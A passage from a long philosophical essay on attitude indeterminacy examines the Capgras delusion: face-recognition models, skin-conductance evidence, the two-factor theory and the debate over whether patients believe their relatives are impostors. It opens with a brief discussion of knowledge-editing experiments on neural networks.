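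Some of this damage may not be the loss of a belief. On a different set of questions, Hase and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of correct answers stayed the same after a correction, compared with about 75 per cent of incorrect ones. Most of the incorrect answers that changed became different mistakes. A model that was only guessing where someone studied had no settled belief to lose. The researchers also changed each of 10,444 answers in turn and found that every answer was linked to at least one other. Changing an answer altered about 180 others on average, and the researchers could see no reason why some answers were linked and others were not.

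These experiments give some support to Ramsey and colleagues, since changing one fact often disturbed unrelated ones. But a clumsy edit can damage facts that the network stores separately. An edit that changed only the intended fact would not prove separate storage either, because the new training might simply add an exception on top of what was already there. To support the claim that one stored belief causes an answer, researchers would have to identify the state before changing it and predict which answers will change and which will stay the same.

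## How two recognition responses come apart in the Capgras delusion

A person with the Capgras delusion maintains that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a partner, a parent or a child. The French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras and his intern Jean Reboul-Lachaux described it in 1923. Their patient, Madame M., said that doubles had replaced her husband, her children and her neighbours. She also said that new doubles kept replacing the old ones, and Ellis and Lewis (2001) report that she claimed her husband had had 80 doubles.

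The delusion is rare, and *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* notes that most reports concern a single patient. It most often accompanies schizophrenia, but it can also follow a head injury or occur in dementia. Capgras patients are a better test case than the office door for whether conflicting responses leave a system without a determinate belief, because they plainly believe many things and we can ask them who is standing in front of them.

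### DS and his parents

Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. His speech and intelligence recovered remarkably over the next year, and he seemed alert and lucid when the researchers met him. But he took his father for an impostor and, with less conviction, his mother too. "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor," he said. When they asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS said that this surprised him too, and suggested that his father might have hired the man to take care of him and pay his bills.

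DS's parents reported that he never took them for impostors on the telephone. In *Phantoms in the Brain*, where Ramachandran calls him Arthur, his father adds that he readily recognised old college roommates, his best friend from childhood and former girlfriends. Ramachandran concludes that DS had not simply forgotten his parents and was not simply "crazy", because neither would explain why he took them for impostors only when he looked at them.

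DS could consistently recognise his father's voice on the telephone and call the man in the kitchen an impostor if he thought that his real father was living somewhere else and a lookalike was living in the house. These responses therefore don't establish that he had one belief when he heard his father and the opposite belief when he saw him. A better test would be to have his father telephone from the next room and walk in while still talking. The parents' report does show that DS could identify them by voice, which suggests that something went wrong between seeing a face and accepting it as theirs.

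### From a face to a person

In 1986 the psychologists Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young published a model of face recognition that others have built on since. Ellis and Lewis describe its stages. When DS's father walks in, DS's visual system forms a description of his face as seen from DS's angle, then one that stays the same when his expression changes. DS uses separate processes to work out his father's mood and read his lips. The stable description activates a *face recognition unit*, which responds to one familiar face, and the unit activates a *person identity node* for his father. The node gives access to what DS knows about his father, such as his job, and then to his name.

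Either a face or a voice can activate the node, much as any observed feature can activate the central unit in Yudkowsky's second network. This explains how DS could recognise his father by telephone even if there was a fault on the visual side. But the visual side seemed to work too, since DS said that the man looked exactly like his father. The model has a single route from face to person, and damage to that route should make a face harder to recognise. The model does not obviously explain how a patient could recognise a face and still deny that it belongs to the person he knows.

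In 1990, Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed an explanation based on prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise familiar faces. Some patients with prosopagnosia still show emotional arousal when they see someone they know. Ellis and Young suggested that the Capgras delusion is the reverse, which *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* calls "inverse prosopagnosia". The patient consciously recognises the face but lacks the arousal that normally comes with a familiar one. He sees his wife's features without the feeling he expects, and explains this by concluding that she is a double, a robot or whatever else current technology suggests to him.

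Their original proposal placed the two responses on separate pathways through the brain. The conscious response ran along the ventral route, on the underside, and the emotional one along the dorsal route, over the top. Hirstein and Ramachandran object that the dorsal route mainly carries information from the edge of the visual field, whereas people look straight at the faces of those they talk to. Unlike the dorsal route, the ventral route also has dense connections to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Hirstein and Ramachandran propose instead that the ventral face areas work but are disconnected from the emotional system. Nora Breen and colleagues reached a similar view in 2000. In their model, every face passes through the same early stages of recognition before the signal divides. One branch then leads to the person's identity and the other to the emotional response.

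### Measuring the missing response

The proposal led to a testable prediction. People usually sweat very slightly more when they see a familiar face than when they see a stranger's, and electrodes on two fingers can detect this as a rise in how well the skin conducts electricity. This *skin conductance response* peaks between one and five seconds after the face appears. If Ellis and Young were right, this response would be no stronger in Capgras patients when they saw people they knew than when they saw strangers.

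Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, compared five people with the delusion, five psychiatric patients without it, and five middle-aged members of the public. Both comparison groups had stronger autonomic responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. Because the Capgras patients' responses to faces were small overall, the researchers expressed each response as a proportion of the person's largest one, in case a real difference was otherwise too small to notice. When the researchers repeatedly played a loud tone, the Capgras patients responded as strongly as the healthy group at first and got used to it at the same rate, so their sweat glands and capacity for arousal were working. Medication could not easily explain the result either, since the psychiatric comparison group was taking similar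 drugs.

Hirstein and Ramachandran tested DS three times over six weeks, showing him photographs of his family and famous people mixed with photographs of strangers. His average responses, in microsiemens, were 0.12 to familiar faces and 0.03 to unfamiliar ones in the first session, 0.64 and 0.55 in the second, and 0.46 and 0.72 in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant, whereas five of six students showed a significant difference. DS saw at most seven familiar faces in a session, so the test might have missed a modest effect, and in the first session his average response was higher to familiar faces, as is normal. But in the third session it was lower, and most of the students showed the effect with just as few familiar faces. Hirstein and Ramachandran call their result highly tentative. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton,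 2010) cites four studies that found the same pattern.

Some of DS's responses came late, 4.5 to 6 seconds after the photograph appeared. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that he responded after working out who the person was. If so, his emotional system could still react to his father, but seeing his father's face no longer triggered the reaction directly.

DS had a flat response to Clinton's photograph but did not think that Clinton was an impostor. Hirstein and Ramachandran answer that people expect a glow when they see a parent but not when they see the postman, so only its absence for the parent needs explaining. Some support comes from *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*, which reports that healthy people have larger bodily responses to loved ones than to other well-known people, and larger responses to famous people than to strangers.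 If DS's response to every face fell to the level for strangers, it would fall furthest for the people he loved.

The same account should apply to other senses. Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues describe a patient with the reverse of DS's pattern in *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*. Familiar faces produced the normal bodily response but familiar voices did not, and the researchers interpret the case as a Capgras delusion specific to voices. The two patients suggest that each sense has its own connection to the emotional response, and that either can fail alone.

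### More than one kind of covert recognition

Psychologists use the term *covert recognition* for signs in the body or in task performance that someone recognises a face he says he doesn't recognise. These signs include the skin response and changes in reaction time. In an interference task, a person sees a name and a face together and must decide quickly whether the name belongs to a politician. He answers more slowly if the face belongs to someone in another line of work, even though he could ignore the face. In a priming task, he sees a face and then a name, and must decide whether the name is famous. He answers faster if the face and name belong to the same person.

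One patient with prosopagnosia had shown both the skin response and the effects on reaction time, so a single hidden process might have produced both. Ellis, Lewis and colleagues (2000), in *Automatic without autonomic responses to familiar faces*, tested this idea on BP, a woman with the Capgras delusion. Her skin responded no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but her reaction times on the priming and interference tasks showed the normal effects. A single process therefore cannot account for both responses. In Breen's model, BP lacked the skin response because the emotional branch that produces it was not working, while the reaction-time effects remained because they come from the branch that leads to the person's identity.

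"Covert" is an odd word for BP's priming, since she could also say whose faces she was looking at. Her results show that she recognised faces automatically as well as consciously, but they tell us less about her delusion. Ellis and Lewis describe these tasks as using famous faces, and people do not usually develop the delusion about celebrities. Even if her supposed impostor's face had sped up her response to his name, it might only have shown that he resembled the person she thought he had replaced, since a good double of Clinton would probably also make us quicker to read "Clinton".

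This raises a doubt about whether a Capgras patient's responses conflict at all. The intact branch may indicate only that the man looks like his father, and a flat skin response is not positive evidence that the man is someone else. Garry Young (not the Young of the face-recognition model) describes the problem in *Amending the revisionist model of the Capgras delusion* (2014). When a healthy man meets his wife, her identity node becomes active and his arousal rises. When he meets a stranger, neither happens. The Capgras patient has an active node but low arousal, which fits neither pattern.

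On this description, the low arousal is evidence against the woman being the patient's wife only because the brain expects higher arousal. Ellis and Lewis add an *integrative device* to Breen's model to compare the actual response with the expected one. It receives the person's identity from one branch and the emotional response from the other. It does a similar job to the unit that combined the face and voice estimates in the office door. Ellis and Lewis admit that nobody knows how the device works, and they do not say whether it is a separate part of the brain or belongs to the face-recognition system.

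### Why a missing response is not enough

An impostor is a strange explanation for a missing feeling. Hirstein and Ramachandran ask why the patient doesn't just think that the man is his father but that his own feeling of warmth is gone. Some people seem to do this. Patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also respond no more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. But Daniel Tranel, who had studied them, told Coltheart and colleagues that these patients correctly identify their spouses and other relatives.

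Coltheart and colleagues conclude that the missing response is necessary for the delusion but not sufficient. This is the basis of the *two-factor theory*. The first factor, the missing response, explains why the patient thinks of an impostor. The second, an impairment in evaluating beliefs, explains why he does not dismiss the idea. The theory also applies to other delusions. For example, some people with a paralysed left arm insist that it belongs to someone else, but many people with the same paralysis never do.

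Ellis and Lewis point out that the frontal patients may still have the emotional response to their wives, and the damage may only prevent it from reaching the skin. They would then have nothing unusual to explain, and their lack of a delusion would not show that a second factor is necessary. This difficulty does not arise for a woman whom Young discusses, from a paper by Martha Turner and Max Coltheart. After the woman had surgery for epilepsy, her mother seemed to her like a cardboard image. "Just didn't feel like her," she said, and she found it frightening, but she never concluded that her mother was someone else. If she had the same first impairment as a Capgras patient, something else kept her from the delusion.

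There is less agreement about the second factor. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest damage to a mechanism in the right hemisphere that normally rejects implausible explanations. A scan of DS's brain showed damage on both sides, most prominently at the front, which fits this suggestion but does not rule out others. Coltheart and colleagues describe the reasoning in terms of probability, using figures that Young reports. They start with odds of 99 to 1 that the woman who looks like the patient's wife is his wife. The flat response makes it more likely that she is a stranger if that response is more than 99 times as probable with a stranger as with his wife. They think it could be, and that the patient therefore concludes by normal reasoning that she is a stranger.

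Ryan McKay objects that a perfect double is far less likely than this. He suggests a chance of 1 in 3,650 and considers even that generous. For the double to be the more probable explanation, a flat response would then have to be over 3,650 times as probable with a stranger as with the man's wife, and McKay thinks it is not. In *Delusional Inference*, he proposes that the second factor is a bias towards whatever best explains the evidence, however improbable it was beforehand. Young replies that nobody knows which numbers to use, and he is right that the calculation cannot settle the matter. A brain that has responded to the man's wife every day for ten years might treat a flat response to her as almost impossible.

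But the patient has other evidence besides the flat response. The woman wears his wife's clothes and remembers their holidays, and sound reasoning would combine this with the missing response, as the office door combined a face with a voice. Young quotes another of Turner and Coltheart's patients, who did this as he began to recover. He noticed that the "lady" in his house knew about things that had happened 40 years earlier, wondered how she knew, and worked out that she had been his wife, Mary, all along. So even if normal reasoning can first suggest an impostor, we still need to explain why further reasoning does not lead most patients to reject the idea.

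### Whether the belief arrives complete

Coltheart and colleagues hold that the delusion arises from unconscious processes, whereas most earlier researchers assumed that the patient forms it because of a strange experience. People are not aware of their autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating, so a man cannot notice that it has failed to respond to his wife. In their view, his brain unconsciously registers the failure, searches for an explanation and accepts one. The first thing he is aware of is the belief "That isn't my wife". He does have strange experiences afterwards, such as finding what seems to be a stranger living in his house, but the belief causes these.

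Young objects that a belief formed this way would seem to come from nowhere. The patient sees his wife looking as she always does, nothing feels different, and suddenly he thinks she is not his wife. Why wouldn't he dismiss this as a stray thought, as people dismiss a sudden idea of jumping off a railway platform? Turner and Coltheart suggest that an unconscious checking system normally attaches a feeling of doubt to dubious thoughts, and that in delusion this system fails, so the thought arrives with conviction. Young replies that if the thought came from normal reasoning, as Coltheart and colleagues claim, it is unclear why a working system would mark it as dubious.

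Young also argues from the case of the recovering patient. The patient's first impairment seems to have remained, so the idea that Mary was an impostor kept coming back, but he now rejected it. If the unconscious process had produced a finished belief before, it would be hard to explain why it now produced only a thought, so Young concludes that it produces only a thought in both cases. The thought enters consciousness with a feeling of estrangement, which makes it seem worth taking seriously, and the patient comes to believe it because it explains the feeling. Once he believes it, he no longer feels oddly distant from his wife, because he now feels about her as anyone would about a stranger.

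Young's case for the feeling is the stronger part of his argument. The woman with the cardboard mother described such a feeling vividly, although Young has to assume that her impairment matches that of Capgras patients. Capgras and Reboul-Lachaux also wrote that Madame M. developed a feeling of strangeness that "jostles with the feeling of familiarity", as quoted in Nautilus. Coltheart and colleagues are right that nobody feels their own skin conductance, but the brain's emotional response to a face may affect both the sweat glands and how the person seems. Someone can notice that a person seems different without noticing any change in their own sweating.

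The argument from recovery depends more on what a belief is. For a dispositionalist, whether a thought counts as a belief depends on what the person goes on to say, do and feel. The same thought could therefore belong to a belief during the illness but not during recovery, which would explain the difference without adding a new stage. Mandelbaum, who thinks that we believe whatever we store, might say that the recovering patient still believes that Mary is an impostor, but also that she is not. *What is Capgras delusion* (2022), a later statement of the two-factor theory, comes closer to Young in claiming that the weak bodily response prompts a delusional *idea*, which becomes a belief only if the patient's evaluation of hypotheses is also impaired.

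If there is such an interval between idea and belief, it is a natural place to look for attitude indeterminacy. Young compares the thought in this interval to a kind of imagining in which someone is at least slightly inclined to think that what he imagines is true. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie place this kind of imagining on a continuum with belief. Somewhere along that continuum, there may be no fact about whether the patient is entertaining the idea of an impostor or believes in one. But this would happen while the delusion is forming, and patients do not sound undecided once it has formed.

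### One answer from conflicting responses

Ellis and Lewis describe Alan Davies, a British teacher who came to believe after a car crash that his wife, Christine, had died in it and that an impostor was living with him. He successfully sued the other driver for the distress this caused him, and continued to insist that she was dead. Some patients have been prepared to kill the supposed impostor. In patients like Davies, one part of the brain recognises the wife's face and another part fails to respond to it, but this conflict does not make them waver over whether she is their wife. The conflict occurs below the level of what they assert, and an impostor who looks just like her would explain both responses.

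The Capgras delusion is a problem for the premise that when a system's identification responses conflict, nothing determines a single answer for the system as a whole. Something in these patients determines what they say, even though what they say is wrong. A defender of the premise could reply that a sincere assertion is only one more response and may not show what the patient believes. But the defender can no longer argue only from the conflict between recognizing the face and lacking the feeling of familiarity.

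DS's answers were less stable than Davies's. He sometimes identified his father correctly in a photograph and, a few minutes later, remembered it as a picture of a man who looked like his father. His father also tried a trick. He told DS that the man of the past weeks had been an impostor, whom he had sent to China, and that he was the real father. DS seemed to accept this. When the researchers asked who had brought him to the laboratory, he said "My father", and told them that the other man had gone back to China. Even at his best, though, he never said that there had been no impostor, and a week later he said that the impostor had returned. His father had noticed that DS accepted him only "intellectually" and not yet emotionally, as we would expect if DS had changed his story but still lacked the emotional response.

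## Whether the Capgras patient believes that the relative is an impostor

Alan Davies insisted that his wife was dead and that an impostor was living with him, and he sounded as though he believed it. *Doxasticism* is the view that delusions are beliefs, and *anti-doxasticism* denies it. The standard diagnostic manual of American psychiatry is doxasticist, since it defines a delusion as a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, traces doubts about doxasticism back to the 1910s, when the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that patients who claim to be dogs rarely bark.

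### What patients say and do

The first reason to think that patients believe the relative is an impostor is the way they talk. They tell their families and doctors so, apparently sincerely, and keep saying it even when it only causes them trouble. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Doxasticism*, takes their willingness to accept this trouble as a sign of conviction. They can also discuss the claim and give reasons for it, as DS did. Another patient, MF, gave up the idea that his wife was an impostor when someone pointed out that the ring she was wearing, which he had bought her, had his initials on it.

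Some patients also act as if they believe the relative is an impostor. Noordhof describes a man who spoke gently to the supposed impostor and seemed pleased to see her. But he questioned her about their past, went out once to look for his real wife, and urged the impostor to come to the police station with him to report the disappearance. *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes an 84-year-old man who demanded to see his wife's identity card and threatened to report her to the police. When she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. A mother who took her daughter for an impostor refused food because she feared poison.

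Porcher reports that Hans Förstl and colleagues reviewed 260 cases of delusional misidentification in 1991 and found physical violence in 18 per cent of them. This figure covers several delusions, including the Fregoli delusion, in which the patient takes strangers for a familiar person in disguise, but Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, gives the same percentage as a rate for Capgras alone. Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025), in *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, found 16 case reports of severe violence by people with such delusions. Thirteen of these people had Capgras, and the most common offence was homicide. But the researchers looked only for violent cases, so their review does not show how common violence is.

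Violence is also rather unspecific evidence of what the patient believes. A frightened and suspicious man might hit his wife whether or not he thinks she is someone else. Asking for her identity card is better evidence, because it makes little sense unless he doubts who she is.

### What patients leave undone

Other patients make the same claim and do none of this. They don't look for the missing wife or call the police about the stranger in the house, and they keep eating and sleeping beside her. Porcher says that most Capgras patients fail to draw the obvious consequences of their delusion, although he gives no figure. When a person sincerely asserts a claim but it doesn't guide the rest of their conduct, philosophers call this *behavioural circumscription*. The claim may also have little effect on the patient's feelings, so that he shows no concern about what has happened to his real wife.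 It may not affect his other opinions either, so that he never wonders how anyone could have found such a perfect double.

Patients therefore differ a great deal. A conclusion about what the man who wanted to go to the police believes may not apply to a man who shares a bed with the supposed impostor and never asks where his wife is.

### Excuses for doing nothing

Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defend doxasticism by adopting a dispositional account of belief. Perhaps something keeps a Capgras patient from acting on his belief, as the gunman kept Joe from mentioning his beer. Noordhof suggests that the patient avoids thinking through the idea of an impostor because doing so would wreck his daily life. His relatives and doctors also keep telling him that he is wrong, which may discourage him from building on the idea even though he rejects what they say. His wife's voice may also still sound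 like hers.

Schwitzgebel objects that to be a belief, a state must play the role of belief in this person, not just in people generally. Noordhof answers that if the patient is always in excusing conditions, his belief need never play its usual role. This seems too generous, because Joe's excuse ends when the gunman leaves, but if an excuse could be permanent, we could ascribe almost any belief to anyone.

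Carolina Flores similarly thinks that deluded patients have the capacity to respond rationally to evidence against their delusions, but that something masks it. Noordhof objects in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism* by comparing them to an injured runner who always has to stop before two miles. It would be odd to say that the runner has a masked capacity to run two miles, because at the moment he can't. By the same standard, a patient whom something always prevents from treating his wife as an impostor may lack the disposition to do so.

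Noordhof could reply that the injury is in the runner, whereas some of the pressure on the patient comes from other people. This reply can at least be tested. If the patient's relatives and doctors stopped arguing with him, he should start looking for his wife if he believes she has been replaced and their pressure was keeping him from acting on it, but not if he lacks the disposition to look for her.

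Lisa Bortolotti defends doxasticism, the view that delusions are beliefs, without relying on excuses. She points out that people hold many ordinary beliefs on poor evidence, fail to reconcile them with their other beliefs, and don't act on them. If this kind of irrationality shows that delusions are not beliefs, then many superstitions are not beliefs either. She requires only that a belief have some connection to the person's other attitudes, some sensitivity to evidence and some effect on behaviour, and that the person be able to give some reasons for it. DS seems to meet these standards.

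Tumulty accepts Bortolotti's comparison but suggests the opposite conclusion, that neither the delusions nor the ordinary states are full beliefs. She also warns that such low standards may count too many states as beliefs. For example, a man who shares his bed with his wife and chats to her about their children probably meets the standards for believing that she *is* his wife. If he also meets them for believing that she is an impostor, he has two directly contradictory beliefs. That would make delusions look much stranger than ordinary beliefs, whereas Bortolotti wanted to show that the two are irrational in the same way.

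A doxasticist could accept the contradiction. Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, asks what would follow if Mandelbaum were right that people automatically believe whatever they entertain and need effort to reject it afterwards. Some of the evidence for this view comes from an experiment in which Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", and then told them whether each one was true. When participants had to listen for a tone at the same time, they were worse at remembering that false definitions were false, but no worse at remembering that true ones were true. Other researchers ran similar experiments and got very different results.

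The patient could then hold his two beliefs in separate fragments, one guiding what he tells his doctor and the other guiding how he behaves at home. But if Mandelbaum is right that we believe whatever we entertain, the doctor who hears the patient's claim also believes it, at least for a moment. Unlike her, the patient keeps asserting it, but we can't determine from a theory of how beliefs begin whether that is enough for belief in any stronger sense.

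### Imagining an impostor

Gregory Currie holds that the patient only imagines that his wife is an impostor and mistakes this imagining for a belief. On this view, the patient is wrong about his own mind as well as about his wife. This would explain why the idea can contradict his other beliefs, since we can imagine things that we believe are false. It would also explain why he doesn't call the police, as we don't report crimes we have only imagined. He is still sincere, because he thinks he believes what he says.

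It is hard to see how he could keep making this mistake without coming to believe the delusion. Someone who thinks he believes that a bridge is closed will tell people it is closed and plan another route, which is most of what believing it involves. As Noordhof notes, Currie himself admits that a patient who thinks he believes his delusion will probably come to believe it. Neil Levy adds in *Imagination and delusion* that ordinary people often slip from imagining something to believing it. People who claim to channel spirits may start by pretending, and their guides tell beginners to stop asking whether they are producing the voices themselves.

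Philip Gerrans, who defends a view related to Currie's, replied to Levy that imagination can guide action without becoming belief. A parent whose teenager is late home may phone friends and drive around the suburbs without believing that the child is in hospital. Gerrans thinks that deluded patients don't come to believe what they imagine because they can't use the mental resources needed to test it. Levy objects that patients would then be more rational than the rest of us in one respect, since we do tend to believe what we imagine. Gerrans's example also weakens the case for thinking that delusions are imaginings, because if imagining an accident can send a parent out in the car, a patient's failure to look for his wife is not much evidence that he is only imagining.

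Currie also meant his account to explain why patients tolerate contradictions. Noordhof points out that a patient who mistakes his imagining for a belief will think that he has two contradictory beliefs. If having them would bother him, thinking that he has them should too.

Andy Egan, who also recommends fragmentation, proposes that delusions are "bimaginings", which are partly like beliefs and partly like imaginings. He argues that the usual features of belief need not occur together. A state might arise as imaginings do, for example, and still guide some of the patient's actions as a belief would. Porcher finds this ad hoc, because if each new mixture of features gets its own name, we might as well call delusion an attitude of its own, and perhaps Capgras another.

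Noordhof objects that we don't know what else to expect of someone who bimagines something. We have plenty of expectations about beliefs, and we can often explain why someone fails to meet them. In an example from Amy Kind, a man whose partner has just died hears a noise in the next room and for a moment takes it to be her. We don't need a new attitude to describe him, because he just hasn't yet absorbed the news. This explanation works well for the first few weeks after a death but is less convincing for a delusion that lasts for years, so Egan's proposal would be more attractive if researchers found the same mixture of features in other conditions and could predict how it behaves.

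Keith Frankish compares the patient to a lawyer, who may take her client's innocence as a premise at work without believing in it. A patient may likewise adopt a policy of reasoning as if his wife were an impostor, but drop it when following it would mean losing his home and family. This fits the fact that many patients live quietly with the supposed impostor. But the lawyer has an obvious reason for her policy, and it is hard to see why a patient would adopt such a distressing one unless it seemed to him that his wife really was an impostor.

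### Neither a definite attitude nor a definite content

Tumulty applies Schwitzgebel's account of in-between belief to a man who says that someone has kidnapped his wife and replaced her with an impostor, but who never reports the kidnapping and calmly shares a bed with the woman he calls an impostor. In Tumulty's view, his conduct makes it wrong to say flatly that he believes his claim, and it leaves the content of his attitude unsettled even though he readily makes the claim. She sees no need to attribute some other attitude to him instead.

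A simpler explanation for some of the inaction is that we may have misidentified what the patient believes. We expect someone who believes his wife has been kidnapped to call the police, but we don't so clearly expect it of someone who believes only that the woman in his kitchen is not his wife. DS thought that his father might have hired the man who was living with him, which would give DS no reason to call the police. Attributing the wrong belief to a patient does not show that he has no determinate belief.

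Noordhof adds that patients with a single delusion seem to know what their words mean, because they use them normally on other subjects. DS knew what "father" meant. But we cannot infer from this whether he took the man for a stranger, a hired double, or just somehow the wrong person. If a patient's other words and actions fit all of these equally well, Tumulty's doubt about content remains.

Tumulty also has to distinguish people who hold a belief badly from people who do not hold it, and she does so with the idea of *virtual control*. Someone who believes that her boss is kind may never have thought about why, but she could defend the belief, however poorly, if a colleague challenged it, and she would look into reports that he had been cruel.

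Porcher describes JK, a woman with the Cotard delusion, who said that she was dead. Researchers asked her whether her heartbeat and her ability to feel heat and cold showed that she was alive. She answered that she had these feelings even though she was dead, so they clearly were not evidence of life. Her premise was absurd, but she responded to the objection, which is what Tumulty looks for in a believer.

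Tumulty thinks that many deluded patients do not even explain objections away, as JK did. She cites a study by Buchanan and colleagues, in which interviewers confronted patients with facts that counted against their delusions. Of the 33 patients who sometimes acted on their delusions, 9 ignored the challenge and 12 changed how convinced they were, at least during the interview. Of the 56 who did not act on them, 45 ignored the challenge and 8 changed how convinced they were. Only one patient, from the group who acted, explained the fact away.

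The study was not specifically about Capgras, but its figures suggest that the patients were in quite different states. About 27 per cent of those who acted on their delusions ignored the challenge, compared with 80 per cent of the others. Patients who behaved more like believers outside the interview also tended to respond more like believers in it. This counts against any single verdict on all patients, including that none of them has a determinate belief. One interview is also a limited test, since a patient who has heard the same objection from his whole family may be too tired of it to answer.

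In *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, Tumulty argues that Bayne and Pacherie's own dispositional account of belief undermines their claim that delusions are beliefs. She says that on such an account, delusions are genuine beliefs only if ordinary expectations about believers play a large part in determining what belief is, and that deluded patients don't meet those expectations.

### How ordinary people describe a patient

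Rose, Buckwalter and Turri concluded from five studies, reported in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (2014), that people ordinarily regard delusions such as Capgras as stereotypical beliefs. According to Porcher, the studies also showed that frequent assertion influenced whether people ascribed a belief more strongly than even a long and consistent record of other behaviour did.

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) then put the question to 5,788 people in 22 countries, using 17 languages, in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*. The participants read a story about Don, who has been married to Katherine for ten years when a car crash injures his brain. He recovers remarkably well, but he tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced Katherine. In one version, he now refuses to eat with her, go to the cinema with her or sleep in the same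 bed. In the other, he still does all of these things. Each participant read one version, answered a comprehension question, and then had to say either that Don believes Katherine is an impostor or that he does not.

Rose and colleagues excluded 234 people who got the check question wrong, which left 5,554. Of these, 91 per cent said that Don believed Katherine was an impostor when his actions matched his words, and 80 per cent said so when they did not. The difference was larger in some places, including Mongolia (27 percentage points) and the Chinese city of Guangzhou (34). When Don went on living with Katherine as before, participants in Iran were divided over whether he believed she was an impostor, and only a narrow majority in Guangzhou said that he did.

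Rose and colleagues propose that people ascribe a belief to anyone who sincerely asserts it, whatever else he does, and consider his other behaviour only if he has asserted nothing or may not be sincere. If everyone followed this rule, both versions of the story would have received the same answers, but the answers differed by 11 percentage points. The researchers accept that a minority may not follow it and that the size of this minority varies with culture and language.

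Participants had to answer yes or no, even if they thought that Don only half believed that Katherine was an impostor. The survey therefore could not detect the judgement that Schwitzgebel and Tumulty consider correct. The researchers also did not ask whether Don believes that Katherine is his wife. If many people had said yes to that as well, the result would support the view that Don has two conflicting beliefs instead of one clear one. Participants were not told that Don is sincere, either. All 25 English speakers whom Rose and colleagues informally asked thought that he probably was, but some participants who answered no may have disagreed.

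Even so, the surveys undermine a claim many philosophers had made without evidence, that people stop ascribing a belief when someone's actions don't match his words. This is most awkward for dispositionalists, who use the ordinary stereotype of a believer to say what belief is. If assertion counts for so much in that stereotype, Don fits it better than Tumulty would expect. She can reply that we often ascribe beliefs because it is convenient, or to encourage people to live up to them. So we may be right to say that Don believes Katherine is an impostor, even if this isn't strictly true.

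Wilkinson goes further and argues that ordinary usage may be mistaken. He follows Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that believing is a relation to a possible state of affairs and requires acting as if that state were actual when the circumstances call for it. On this view, people can be sincere and still wrong about their own beliefs, and some deluded patients do not believe what they say. If Marcus was right, 80 per cent of the vote cannot settle whether Don has the belief.

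The surveys also provide no evidence about real patients, because the researchers made up what Don says and does and then asked people how to describe him. Someone would have to study an actual patient to learn whether he would search for his wife if nobody contradicted him.

### Whether to drop the question

Porcher thinks researchers should stop asking whether delusions are beliefs and study how they arise. He suspects the dispute is about a word. Both sides agree that delusions affect thought, feeling and action differently from ordinary beliefs, and they disagree only about whether the difference is large enough that delusions shouldn't be called beliefs. This may be like arguing about whether a cucumber is a fruit, where the answer depends on whether we are doing botany or cooking. Porcher uses a test from Richard Dub, under which a dispute is merely verbal if nobody can state it without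 the disputed word.

Part of this dispute passes the test. Noordhof's excuses imply that the patient has dispositions that something is blocking, whereas Tumulty's account allows that he may lack them. We can state this disagreement without the word "belief", and it bears on what the patient would do if the pressure on him stopped. Porcher's suspicion seems better founded for Tumulty and Bortolotti, who might agree about everything a patient would say, do and feel in any situation and still disagree about whether he believes his delusion.

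Porcher also doubts that one description could fit all delusions. He quotes the writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who, during an episode of Cotard delusion, told her husband, crying with joy, that they were both dead. She thought she was in an afterlife and had a second chance to be a better person, so she became more generous and was sweet even to telemarketers. She also thought it made sense to act out a normal life. Someone who saw her answering the telephone as usual might have concluded that her delusion had no effect on her, but it was her reason for behaving normally. A Capgras patient who sits down to dinner with the supposed impostor might also have a reason for playing along, and we would have to ask him to find out.

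### How much the clear case proves

A single patient with both conflicting identification responses and a determinate belief would refute the claim that such conflict always prevents determinate belief. The man who wanted to go to the police seems the best candidate. His questions, his search and what he said all fit the belief that the woman with him was not his wife. His gentleness does not count against this, since people can be kind to strangers. He also meets most of Tumulty's standards for a believer. We would still need evidence that his recognition responses conflicted in the way the skin-conductance studies suggest, and that he was not just reacting to some real change in his wife.

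This man's words and actions support the same answer, so we do not have to decide whether words count for more. He would therefore be a stronger counterexample than the door with the combining unit, which may have no beliefs.

A patient who calls his wife an impostor and goes on living with her as before is a much weaker counterexample. His actions don't support what he says. He has a determinate belief that she is an impostor only if those actions can be outweighed by his sincere assertion, or by something that comes with it, such as his ability to defend the claim and work out what follows from it. The office door has nothing of this kind. Its loudspeaker greets Ann by name, but the door can't defend the greeting if someone objects that she is not Ann.

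Assertion can hardly be necessary for belief in general. In an example of Marcus's that Wilkinson quotes, a man and his dog are stranded in a desert and both hurry towards a mirage. It is natural to say that each believes there is something to drink. But when a creature's responses conflict, assertion might still be the only thing that settles which answer it believes. If so, someone who thinks that conflict removes determinacy could give up that claim about people and keep it for everything that cannot speak. Capgras cases could not refute the narrower claim, because the patients can speak.

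## Recognition without awareness in patients and in damaged networks

Some people with *prosopagnosia*, the loss of the ability to recognise faces, show the reverse of the Capgras pattern. They say they have no idea who someone is, but their skin responses or reaction times are different for that person than for a stranger. We can ask whether a Capgras patient believes what he says about someone's identity, but these patients make no such claim, so the only evidence that they know who the person is comes from responses they are not aware of.

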